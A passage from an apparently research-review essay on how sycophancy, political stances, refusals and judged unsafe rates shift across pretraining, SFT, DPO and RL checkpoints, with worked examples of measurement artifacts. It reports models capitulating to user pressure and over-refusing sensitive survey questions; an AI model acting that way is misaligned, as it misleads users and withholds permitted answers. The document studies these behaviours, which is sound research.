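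Small differences in the SycEval rows could be noise. Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions, and only those the model first answers correctly can count towards the score. Two independent rates near 50% would have to differ by about 4.4 points to fall outside a 95% interval for chance if all 1,000 questions counted, or by about 6.2 points if only half did. Testing every checkpoint on the same questions probably lowers these thresholds somewhat. Olmo 3's rise of 3.3 points at DPO is below both thresholds, while its fall of 17.9 points at SFT is far above them.

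Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and every SFT model scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. The table supports their claim that a model can become sycophantic without preference training. Olmo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came during the final stage, which includes little preference training.

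But the 92% figure depends heavily on the test. On the questions that Blank and colleagues used, the sycophancy rate of Olmo 3's SFT model was only 38% of the DPO model's. Yang and colleagues scored each training dataset by how strongly it activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy, and the highest-scoring datasets were in the SFT data. These scores are limited evidence about what causes sycophancy, because when Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that a similar method had singled out, the trained model's sycophancy hardly changed.

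### How Olmo 3 can become both more and less sycophantic

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints, mostly from pretraining, across 30 lineages. They found that Olmo 3 7B Instruct gave in less than its base model on moral questions, which seems to contradict the large rise at DPO.

In Huang and Cai's test, the user presented a short first-person account and asked whether the action in it was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, using both possible verdicts for every account, so that every checkpoint defended the same answers. The user then stated the opposite opinion, simply challenged the verdict, or added a neutral remark. They measured capitulation as the probability that the assistant changed its verdict under pressure minus the probability that it did so after the neutral remark.

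Part of the apparent contradiction may come from comparing different stages. Huang and Cai compared the base model with the final one, while Blank and colleagues compared the SFT model with the DPO model. Both results can hold, as the SycEval scores for Olmo 3 show. The score falls sharply from base to SFT, then rises part of the way back, leaving the final model still below the base model.

Whether capitulation rises or falls also depends on the subject matter. On moral accounts, Olmo 3 7B's base model had a capitulation score of 0.54 and the Instruct model scored lower. On factual claims, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.50 from base to Instruct. Blank and colleagues also found a rise on factual questions, although the Olmo comparison covers all of post-training.

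Huang and Cai also subtract the rate at which a model changes its answers after a neutral remark. Suppose a model changes 10% of its answers after a neutral remark and 40% after an objection. Blank and colleagues would record 40%, and Huang and Cai would record 0.30. If further training raised both rates by 20 points, the first measure would rise to 60% while the second stayed at 0.30. The model would have become less stable in general without becoming more sensitive to pressure. Neither study ran the other's test at every stage, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement each of these differences explains.

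Olmo 3 7B also has a Think version, which was more prone to capitulate on moral accounts than the base model. Both changes were about 0.15 or less. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change in capitulation from base to final model was 0.11, with increases in some lineages and decreases in others. Larger changes sometimes came much earlier. In a later phase of Olmo 3's pretraining, when developers introduced data containing instructions, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps. In Apertus v1 8B, capitulation stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT.

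Yao and colleagues found little capitulation in base models when the user made a bare challenge, whereas Huang and Cai found it in most. Part of the difference may come from which answers were challenged. Yao and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own, while Huang and Cai assigned verdicts that the model might never have chosen. A model may give up an answer more easily if it wouldn't have given that answer itself.

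At the preference stage, capitulation rises in Olmo 3 7B and OLMo 2 7B and falls in Tülu 3 8B, with weaker evidence of a fall in SmolLM3. The reversals occur between stages. Capitulation in Olmo 3 falls at SFT and then rises on SycEval, while in Tülu 3 it rises at SFT and then falls in the test by Yao and colleagues.

### An unchanged average can hide different questions

Suppose a model gives in to the user on three of ten questions after SFT and on three of ten after DPO. The average is 30% both times, whether the three questions are the same or different. Sycophancy could even rise and then fall on some questions during training while the average stays flat, if it moves in the opposite direction on enough others.

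Huang and Cai measured this for each of their 240 moral accounts. They recorded how much the user's pressure affected the model's answer to each account, then tested whether an earlier checkpoint could predict the pattern in the final model. Some accounts produce changed answers even without pressure, so they first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers alone. They then added its responses to pressure and calculated

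$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error using unpressured and pressured answers}}{\text{squared error using unpressured answers alone}}.$$

$I$ is 0 if the earlier checkpoint's responses to pressure remove none of the remaining error, and 1 if they remove all of it. Huang and Cai calculated $I$ on accounts they had not used to fit the prediction.

Pretraining checkpoints predicted little about which questions the final model would give way on, even in models that already capitulated often. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, $I$ was 0.53 at SFT and 0.92 at DPO. Much of the final pattern therefore appeared during the preference stage. For the Think version, $I$ was already 0.89 at SFT and rose only to 0.91 at DPO. The preference stage can therefore change which questions a model gives way on, but it doesn't always.

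Models built on the same base can respond very differently when a user disagrees with them. One account they judged describes someone who baked cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and used peanuts instead of chocolate chips. The user's opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own Instruct model, which has the same base.

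This matters for someone who checks a model before release. For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai listed the 20% of accounts on which the final model was most sensitive to pressure. Of the accounts on a same-length list from its DPO checkpoint, 90% were also on the final model's list. The overlap was 50% for a list from another model with the same base, and would be 20% for accounts chosen at random.

A simpler reason the DPO checkpoint predicts the final model so well is that it comes right before the last stage. If that stage changes little, the two models will be similar whatever changed during DPO. In OLMo 2 32B, most of the final pattern appeared during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than during DPO. The study's uncertainty intervals reflect variation between accounts, not between repeated training runs, so a second DPO run from the same SFT model might produce a different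 pattern.

Yao and colleagues found another large change on questions where the amplification theory predicts little movement under weak optimization. In their test, the user replied to a correct answer with "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. On the fifth of questions where it was most certain, the Mistral 7B base model almost never switched to X, while the Instruct model nearly always did. A purely per-prompt theory could explain this only with strong optimization or a large difference in reward. A general habit of complying with objections, learned elsewhere in training, would explain it more easily. The comparison covers all of Mistral's post-training, so it can't show whether preference training was responsible.

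### What happens within a single run

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements within a training run. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for 1,000 steps with GRPO, using a language model to score each answer from 1 to 5 according to a written rubric. This method closely resembles RLHF, with AI ratings in place of human comparisons.

They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that tend to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one model with a rubric that emphasized it and another with a rubric that favored its opposite. The supportiveness rubric, for example, rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and the opposing rubric rewarded honest criticism. They then tested checkpoints on about 3,300 messages and recorded how often each model agreed when it should have pushed back.

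| Training step | Emphasized minus suppressed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The gap keeps growing and shows no sign of turning back. By step 250, it was positive for all 20 values, so the rubrics' effect is small but consistent. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. As with the DPO teachers, the direction depended on what the training rewarded.

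But a growing gap does not show that sycophancy itself kept rising. Suppose the emphasized models agreed inappropriately 38%, 42% and 40% of the time at three checkpoints, and the suppressed models did so 37.7%, 40.9% and 37.1% of the time. Both rates would peak at the middle checkpoint, even as the gap grew from 0.3 to 1.1 to 2.9 points. At step 1,000, the end of training, the actual averages were 39.88% for the emphasized models, 36.93% for the suppressed ones and 37.89% for a model trained under a neutral rubric. These averages don't show whether either group's rate had already peaked and begun to fall.

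A peak in any one of these runs would also have to be fairly large to be detectable. With 3,300 messages and a rate near 38%, two independent measurements can differ by about 2.3 points through sampling alone, which is close to the average gap at the end of training. Each rubric also had only one run.

Fel and colleagues varied the amount of training differently, by repeating Olmo 3 7B's DPO stage with lower learning rates, which move the model less from its SFT starting point. The resulting models were less sycophantic but also fitted the preference data less well. Over this range, sycophancy only rose with more training. Any decline would have to occur with more training than usual, and lowering the learning rate can't test for that.

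The rise in sycophancy is also avoidable, even with the same pairs and the same amount of preference training. Fel and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged the model from using an internal direction associated with sycophancy when it ranked the two answers. With a suitable penalty, sycophancy stayed near the SFT level while the model kept most of the benefits of DPO on general benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

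None of these results establishes that sycophancy peaks during a preference-training run. The rises in Olmo 3 and OLMo 2 and the fall in Tülu 3 are differences between the checkpoints before and after DPO. Sycophancy could have changed steadily between those checkpoints, or gone past its final level and come partway back.

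## Stated views: political, moral and cultural answers along training

A model can take a side on immigration or the death penalty even when the user has given no opinion. Researchers call this position the answer's stance. Bhatia and colleagues asked the same questions of checkpoints saved during SFT and preference training, so their experiments can show whether stances rise and fall during training as well as where they end up.

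### What a stated view measures

The study used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, adapted from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Averaging these probabilities over a topic's 50 questions gave the model's profile on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

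Such a profile describes how a model tends to answer certain prompts rather than a belief, because its answers on the same issue can change with the wording. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) classified 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of political bias were often unstable across prompts. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, therefore put each policy statement to a model in 72 versions, including paraphrases and negations, and sampled 30 answers to each. A score near 1 or −1 means the model takes the same side almost every time, and a score near 0 means it does not consistently take either side.

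Stated views don't reliably predict conduct either. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to side with one demographic group or another on survey questions, but the models' scores on three tests of social bias did not consistently shift to match. A model that speaks in favor of immigration might still treat immigrants unfairly when it sorts job applications, and only a test of the sorting would show that.

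### Supervised fine-tuning sets most of the profile

Bhatia and colleagues started from Llama 3 base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions.

Training the 3B Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. The share came within the confidence interval of its highest value after 9% of the run. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15 points. The datasets had similar leanings, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

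They then continued training on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used DPO, PPO with a learned reward model (the standard form of RLHF), and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. The table shows the percentage-point changes in support, neutral and oppose answers, in that order, from the start to the end of training on UltraFeedback.

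| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / −5 / +1 | +7 / −13 / +6 | +11 / −10 / 0 |
| Immigration | +11 / −10 / 0 | +2 / −12 / +10 | +18 / −17 / −1 |
| Climate action | +20 / −18 / −1 | +1 / −10 / +10 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training causes minimal to no drift, which is fair for some results but not for the 27-point rise in support for climate action. With 50 questions per topic, a share near 50% has a standard error of up to about seven points, so the smallest changes could be noise, but the largest probably aren't.

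The neutral share falls in all nine cells. The figures appear to come from the 3B Llama model trained on WildChat, in which SFT had raised neutrality on immigration by 38 points. Preference training then lowered it by 10 to 17 points. The change of data and objective between the two stages is enough to explain this rise and fall.

### Why similar answers give little reason for a trend or a peak

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the preference data. They measured the difference in stance between the preferred and rejected answers, which they call the value gap, and found it close to zero for most pairs in both datasets. Most pairs differed in length, tone or style instead.

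By the covariance rule, a stance becomes more common only while it has a reward advantage. If rewards have the same distribution among supporting, neutral and opposing answers to a prompt, that advantage is zero at every optimization strength. Optimization then selects better-written answers within each stance without changing how often the model supports or opposes, so these rates don't peak at an intermediate strength.

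Equal average rewards don't guarantee that a model stays as neutral, however. Suppose half of a model's answers are neutral and earn 0, while the other half take a side and earn 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both halves average 0, but the model takes a side 61% of the time at optimization strength 1 and 79% at strength 2, because the best one-sided answers score higher than all the others. Raters who reward vivid writing could reduce neutrality this way without caring which side an answer takes.

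The value gap also doesn't show direction. If supporting answers win half of the contested pairs and lose the other half, the gap is wide, but the data don't consistently favor either side.

### Pairs that differ on the value

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether a wider gap would move stances further. They had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The next table shows how many percentage points the favored stance gained.

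| SFT data | Topic | Favored stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| WildChat | Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| WildChat | Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| WildChat | Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Alpaca | Immigration | Support | +7 | +28 | +6 |
| Alpaca | Immigration | Oppose | +37 | +26 | −2 |
| Alpaca | Abortion | Support | +11 | +41 | +14 |
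| Alpaca | Abortion | Oppose | +35 | +68 | +7 |

The WildChat rows are for the 3B Llama model. The Alpaca rows are less certain because the paper reports identical changes for the Llama model and Qwen3 4B, which is almost certainly a copying error. The Alpaca rows should therefore count as evidence about one model at most.

DPO moved stances a long way in both directions. Bhatia and colleagues argue that it amplifies stances the SFT model already favors and shifts others only partway. The abortion results don't fit this claim well, because opposition rose by 90 points, which makes it the dominant stance whatever its starting share.

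They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the SFT profile because its KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. In their tests, weakening the penalty did allow larger changes. But PPO moved the Alpaca model by 35 points or more when the labels favored opposition. PPO may change a mostly neutral model less because such a model rarely generates the one-sided answers that PPO would have to reward. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

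DPO also made the WildChat model less neutral in general. The neutral share fell on all 11 topics when the labels favored opposition, and on 10 of 11 when they favored support. On family values, labels favoring opposition raised opposition by 20 points and support by 18. Both answers in every pair were written to take a side, so the model may have learned to be less neutral as well as to prefer the side the labels favored.

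### Looking for a turn within a run

The PPO runs show how political and moral answers change over RLHF steps. Bhatia and colleagues describe a stable profile with minor fluctuations on the ordinary preference datasets, and stances that strengthen, shift partway or stay the same on the synthetic pairs. They don't identify a stance that rises and then falls.

The summary statistics, drift magnitude and drift time, couldn't reveal a peak. Drift magnitude is the last value minus the first. Drift time is the fraction of the run that passes before a stance comes within the confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. Suppose support rises from 20% to 50% by the middle of one run and stays there, while in a second run it rises from 20% to 65% by the middle and then falls to 50%. Both runs have a drift magnitude of 30 points and could have the same drift time, but only the second has a peak.

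The synthetic runs lasted about 890 steps, with a checkpoint roughly every 100. Under DPO, the WildChat model's opposition to immigration came close to its extreme after 56% of the run, or about 500 steps. This drift time would be the same whether opposition plateaued or declined over the remaining checkpoints.

A peak in neutrality would be especially easy to miss. When PPO trained the Alpaca model to favor opposition to climate action, support fell by 41 points and opposition rose by 42, while the neutral share ended 2 points below its starting level. If the reward model scored neutral answers between the other two, neutrality could have risen as neutral answers replaced supportive ones, then fallen as opposing answers replaced neutral ones, as flattery did in the essay example. The change from start to end would be close to zero whether or not neutrality peaked in between.

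The evidence for a peak in stated views during preference training is therefore weak. This reflects unreported statistics more than evidence against a peak, since the checkpoints needed to look for one exist.

### Reversals from opposed datasets

A model's stated view can also shift one way and then back because developers train on one dataset and then on another that favors the opposite view. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes this process in sequential DPO, where each stage uses the previous stage's final model as its reference. The reweighting formula then applies again at each stage, and the changes in log-odds add up across stages.

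Suppose a model gives a supporting answer half the time. A first stage of training on a dataset that favors support adds 2 to the log-odds of support, which raises the share to 88%. A second stage on an equally strong dataset that favors opposition subtracts 2 and returns the share to 50%. If the second stage had used the original model as its reference, the share would be 12%. Support only rises in the first stage and only falls in the second, so a plot across both stages looks like an inverted U.

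Liu and colleagues tested how easily a later training stage can undo an earlier one. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and measured how often a model's answers matched each majority. SFT on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers produced versions of Llama 3.1 8B that matched the Democratic majority between 0% and 99% of the time. They then trained these models again on the same range of mixtures.

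A second round of SFT brought every model to equal agreement with both groups when between 40% and 60% of the new examples were Democratic. After DPO on a balanced mixture, the models stayed close to their earlier stated views. Restoring equal agreement in a strongly partisan model took a clear majority of examples from the other side. This fits the two objectives, since SFT trains a model to match the proportions in its data, while DPO on evenly split comparisons provides little training signal to change the model's starting ratio. Some training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore equal agreement with any mixture.

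A model can also retain its earlier view after a later training stage reverses its answers. When a second stage had made a Republican-leaning model lean Democratic, scaling down that stage's weight changes flipped 59% of the affected answers back. When both stages had favored the same party, scaling down flipped at most 1%. These experiments vary the mixture of opinions, not the number of training steps, so they explain reversals between stages but don't test for a peak within a stage.

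Real training stages need not push a model's views in opposite directions. Ceron and colleagues classified the political documents in Olmo 3's training data and found 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the SFT data, and 4.5 in the DPO data. Since both datasets lean left, their overall balance gives no reason to expect a reversal. DPO could still cause one, because its effect depends on which answers are preferred and which are rejected.

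*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's score on the paper's measure of bias rose at each stage, from 35.8% after SFT to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reports that earlier studies by Santurkar, Perez and their colleagues linked human-feedback training to stronger political views.

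### How refusals change the views that researchers see

Refusal complicates all of these measurements. Bhatia and colleagues count an answer that avoids taking a stance as neutral. When they examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals and 38% balanced discussions. Some of the neutrality that SFT added may therefore be refusal, and a peak in over-refusal could appear in their results as a peak in neutrality.

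Other researchers leave refusals out, which can create a peak in the remaining answers even if the model's underlying positions stay the same. Suppose a model would always support 50 of 100 policies and oppose the other 50. At first it answers every question, so its observed support is 50%. Later it refuses to answer about 20 of the policies it would oppose, and observed support rises to 63% (50 of 80). Later still it also refuses to answer about 20 of the policies it would support, and observed support returns to 50% (30 of 60).

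Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, measured refusals and answers separately. They asked 26 models to answer survey questions from the point of view of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Accuracy is 1 when a model's answer equals the country's average response and 0 when it is as far away as the scale allows. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 29 sensitive questions, on topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance. The last column gives the range of possible accuracy over all the prompts, from the value if every missing answer had scored 0 to the value if every one had scored 1.

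| Stage | Refused (%) | Accuracy when answered | Possible accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5 | 0.477 | 0.38–0.58 |
| SFT | 9.3 | 0.599 | 0.54–0.64 |
| DPO | 18.6 | 0.670 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Final | 35.7 | 0.667 | 0.43–0.79 |

Refusal falls at SFT and then rises. Accuracy on the answered questions rises until DPO and then stays level, but the final model refuses over a third of the prompts, so its overall accuracy could be higher or lower than the SFT model's. When Zahraei and colleagues compared only the items that every stage of the 7-billion-parameter model had answered, accuracy still rose from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO, so the improvement isn't always due to selective refusal.

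They also estimated what the models would have answered when they refused, using the probabilities of the survey options at the first word of the refusal. Across models, these estimates had an average accuracy of 0.718 on the sensitive questions, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave. Leaving out refusals would therefore make the models look slightly less accurate than they could be. But the difference disappeared on a wider set of 222 questions, and the estimate for any single question shifts when the options are relabeled, so these probabilities aren't a reliable record of hidden beliefs either.

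The refusal rates are uncertain too. Three people reviewed 500 responses that the automatic judge had labeled as refusals and found that 136 contained an answer. A typical one said that the model had no survey data but then gave a number. The errors were concentrated in a few wordy models, and correcting them left most models' results much the same. However, if a model's hedging changes during training, the judge's error rate could change too, and that alone could make a curve of stated views change direction.

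## Peaks produced by the way a behavior is measured

Measurement can produce a peak in several ways besides a change in a judge's error rate. Most rates that researchers report depend on two or more quantities, and such a rate can rise and then fall even if each quantity moves in only one direction.

### Push and lead

Yao and colleagues show how this can happen with sycophancy on multiple-choice questions. They record how probable a model makes its own answer and a wrong one, first without any claim from the user and then after a claim such as "I think the answer is B". The lead is the model's preference for its own answer before the claim:

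$$\text{lead} = \log \frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}.$$

The push is the amount by which the claim reduces this lead. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%. Its lead is log(80/10), or about 2.1. If the claim changes the probabilities to 50% and 40%, the lead falls to about 0.2, so the push is about 1.9. This is a large push, but the model still gives the same answer.

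An answer flips to the user's option only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push that large doesn't always cause this flip, because the model can choose a third option instead, though Yao and colleagues found this to be rare.

The next table gives an invented example with five checkpoints. Each question has two options, so an answer flips whenever the push exceeds the lead. The push is the same for every question, and the leads are spread evenly from zero to twice the median.

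| Checkpoint | Push | Median lead | Answers that flip (%) | Flips among questions with leads of 2 to 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 48 | 25 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 58 | 75 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 38 | 90 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 20 | 100 |

The push and the lead both grow throughout, but the flip rate peaks at 58% and returns to its starting value. In this example, the flip rate equals the push divided by twice the median lead, so it rises only when the push grows by a larger percentage than the lead. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the push grows by 40% and the lead by 15%. Between checkpoints 3 and 4, the push grows by 9% and the lead by 67%.

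A user who suggests a wrong answer is most likely to flip the model's answer at checkpoint 3. At checkpoint 5, the suggestion shifts the odds of the model's answers more than at any earlier checkpoint, so the model has not become less susceptible to suggestion. It flips fewer answers only because the model starts out more certain of them. Yao and colleagues point out that greater certainty also makes the model's wrong answers harder to correct.

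The remedy is to compare questions with equal leads, as in the last column, where flips become more common at every checkpoint. Yao and colleagues split the questions each model gets right into five equal-sized groups by lead and plot each group at its median lead, so readers can compare models at the same level of certainty. Comparing the groups by rank alone would not match their leads. In the example, the least certain fifth of questions has leads of up to 1 at the first checkpoint and up to 4 at the last.

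Their measurements show the second half of this pattern, in which flips become rarer as leads grow. Post-training multiplied the median lead over the runner-up answer by about 2 to 20, depending on the model family and dataset, but changed MMLU accuracy by only a few points. The firmer post-trained models flipped less often than their base models, even though the user's claim pushed them at least as much. The lead grew from SFT to DPO in both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, so the flip rate would have fallen over that stage even if the push had stayed constant.

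A model's lead explains less about what it does after it has answered in a conversation. When the user made the same claim in reply to the model's answer, OLMo 2 switched to the wrong answer on every one of the questions it was most certain about. This happened after SFT, after DPO and in the released version. If a model gives in regardless of its lead, a growing lead can't explain why it later gives in less often.

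### Missing and garbled answers

A rate also depends on which answers are counted. Latif and colleagues gave 1,200 harmful prompts to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, and got a final answer to only 765 of them. Of those answers, 140 (18.3%) were unsafe. If the missing answers counted as safe, the unsafe rate would be 11.7%, and if they counted as unsafe, it would be 47.9%.

The answers were missing because the model never finished its reasoning, not because it refused. This happened in 435 cases, usually because the model had started to repeat itself. These responses had a median length of about 58,000 characters, compared with 4,300 for the finished ones. The model had been choosing the most probable token at every step. With random sampling, it finished 97% of its answers to a smaller set of similar prompts.

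If a model learns to finish its answers during training, counting unfinished answers as safe can produce a peak in the reported unsafe rate. Suppose an early checkpoint finishes 50% of its answers, and 40% of those are unsafe. A middle checkpoint finishes 90%, and 36% of those are unsafe. The last finishes 98%, and 15% of those are unsafe. The finished answers become safer throughout, but the reported unsafe rate rises from 20% to 32% and then falls to 15%.

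How a study treats missing answers matters less when unsafe answers are rare. In the same audit, Latif and colleagues counted as safe both GPT-5.5's empty replies and the prompts its provider blocked. These made up 17.6% of its AILuminate results, but leaving them out raised its unsafe rate only from 2.5% to 3.0%.

Base models are the first point on many curves, and they produce many of the unusable answers. In the multiple-choice tests by Yao and colleagues, the Mistral 7B base model failed to give an answer letter in 9.9% of its MMLU trials with a chat template, compared with 0.3% for the Instruct model. In a set of trials with claims that an option was wrong, the base model failed 16% of the time.

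Garbled replies can make a base model look more or less sycophantic, depending on the test. A garbled reply doesn't challenge the user's assumptions, so a judge may record that it accepts them. It doesn't comfort the user either, so it may lower the score for emotional validation. If garbled replies disappear during SFT, the score for accepting assumptions could fall and the score for emotional validation could rise, even if the coherent replies stay the same. Yang and colleagues therefore reported their base models' ELEPHANT scores both with and without the incoherent replies.

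### Questions that enter the count

Many tests of sycophancy count only questions that the model first answers correctly, since giving up a wrong answer can be an improvement. But training changes which questions those are. Yao and colleagues measured 41% accuracy for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and 58% for the Instruct model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The Instruct model's flip rate therefore covers about 40% more questions than the base model's.

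The flip rate can peak when a model starts answering new questions correctly but is less certain about them. Suppose a model correctly answers 40 of 100 questions and gives in to the user on 8 of them, a rate of 20%. After more training, it also answers 20 new questions correctly but gives in on 16 of these, while still giving in on 8 of the original 40. The rate is now 24 out of 60, or 40%. Later, the model gives in on only 4 of the new questions, the same share as for the original ones, and the rate returns to 20%. The rate rose and fell even though the model never became more likely to give in on the original questions and became less likely to give in on the new ones.

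One remedy is to count only the questions the model answers correctly at every checkpoint. However, these tend to be easy questions with large leads, so the results may not apply to harder ones. Huang and Cai avoided this selection by assigning the first verdicts themselves.

### Changes without pressure

Huang and Cai control for answers that change without pressure by using the neutral remark "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B reversed its assigned verdict after this remark with an average probability of 0.46.

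That is close to 0.5, the result for a model whose second verdict is unrelated to its first. An opposing opinion from the user raised the probability by 0.24, to about 0.70. Someone who measured only the 0.70 would conclude that the model usually gives in to pressure, even though most of those reversals would also occur without pressure.

If a model's answers become less stable and then more stable during training, its flip rate under pressure can peak even if its sensitivity to pressure stays constant. Comparing the flip rate under pressure with the flip rate after a neutral remark at the same checkpoint helps detect this.

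Claims inside the question need a control too, because naming an option makes the model more likely to choose it. Yao and colleagues used the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B. It had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B, and between a third and three quarters of the effect of a user insisting on B, the strongest claim in their comparison. If a claim's effect grows during training, the model could therefore be responding more to the mention of a letter rather than deferring more to the person who makes the claim.

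### Floors and ceilings

Subtracting the neutral rate creates another problem, because rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose pressure always adds 2 to the log-odds of changing an answer, while the model becomes steadily less stable.

| Checkpoint | Changed after neutral remark (%) | Changed under pressure (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 28 | 23 |
| Middle | 27 | 73 | 46 |
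| Late | 75 | 96 | 21 |

The difference doubles and then falls by more than half, even though pressure shifts the log-odds by the same amount at each checkpoint. It falls because, at the late checkpoint, most of the answers that pressure could change would change without it.

The ceiling also affects how to interpret the later rise in Olmo 3's capitulation score from 0.24 to 0.59, when its pretraining data began to include instructions. With a neutral rate of 0.46, the score could not have exceeded 0.54, so the neutral rate must have fallen to 0.41 or lower. At least 0.05 of the 0.35 rise therefore came from fewer changes without pressure. The rest could reflect more changes under pressure, a larger fall in the neutral rate, or both.

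In some released models, an opposing opinion already reverses nearly every verdict. Once a score is that high, it can only stay level or fall, so a continued increase in susceptibility may look like a plateau. Huang and Cai compare individual accounts using log-odds instead of probabilities, because the same effect looks smaller in probabilities for accounts that already flip almost always or almost never.

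Log-odds can also mislead when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. A fall from 1% to 0.1% lowers the log-odds by 2.3, about as much as a fall from 50% to 9%, but it affects fewer than one answer in a hundred. Small errors in a very low or very high probability can therefore produce large swings in the log-odds, so it helps to report both probabilities and log-odds.

### Judges that respond to style

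Latif and colleagues measured a peak that depends on the judge. They kept the weights of the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct fixed and varied its temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge counted as unsafe or as fulfilling the harmful request.

| Temperature | SORRY-Bench: Claude Haiku 4.5 | SORRY-Bench: its own judge | AILuminate: Claude Haiku 4.5 | AILuminate: Llama Guard 2 |
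|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 4.2 |
| 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 7.5 |

With Claude Haiku as the judge, the rate of unsafe answers peaks at a temperature of 1.3 on both tests. With other judges, the rate falls as temperature increases on one test (SORRY-Bench's own judge) and rises on the other (Llama Guard). At the highest temperature the model's output had degenerated, and Latif and colleagues attribute the zero rate of unsafe answers to this rather than to safer behavior. A training run that damages a model's writing could produce the same disagreement between judges.

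The judges also disagree about how some models compare. For the base version of Olmo 3 and two models trained from it by reinforcement learning, one on math and one on general tasks, Haiku gave unsafe rates of 50%, 46% and 67%. A GPT judge gave 33%, 41% and 31%, and Claude Opus gave 28%, 20% and 21%. If these were successive checkpoints, only the GPT judge would show a peak. The judges' rankings had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 over a larger set of checkpoints, so the judges broadly agree on which models are safest. But a peak can depend on the order of just three checkpoints, and judges can disagree on that order even when their overall correlation is high.

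Some of the disagreement seems to depend on the style of the answer. Given the same answers, Haiku labeled about 23% unsafe, GPT 16% and Opus 11%. In 134 of the 246 disagreements that Latif and colleagues examined, only Haiku chose the unsafe label, often for borderline explanations, long discussions of harmful topics or ambiguous short answers. These counts don't isolate the effect of length, because longer answers may also differ in content.

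A style-dependent error of this kind could create a peak during preference training, which often makes answers longer. Suppose a judge catches every unsafe answer but also wrongly flags 2% of short safe answers and 15% of long safe answers. The true unsafe rate is 20% at the start of training, 19% in the middle and 10% at the end, and answers change from short to long before the middle checkpoint. The measured unsafe rate is then 22%, 31% and 24%. It peaks in the middle, although the true rate only falls, because false alarms increase before most of that fall.

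Length can also make a judge miss unsafe answers. In their experiments on restoring safety, Latif and colleagues graded only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of any text over 6,000 characters, so harmful instructions in the middle could go undetected. The measured unsafe rate could therefore fall as answers grew longer, even if they were no safer.

### Changes of prompt format

Yang and colleagues, like Latif and colleagues, gave base models a plain prompt and later models a chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. The first step on their curves therefore reflects a change in prompt format as well as a change in model.

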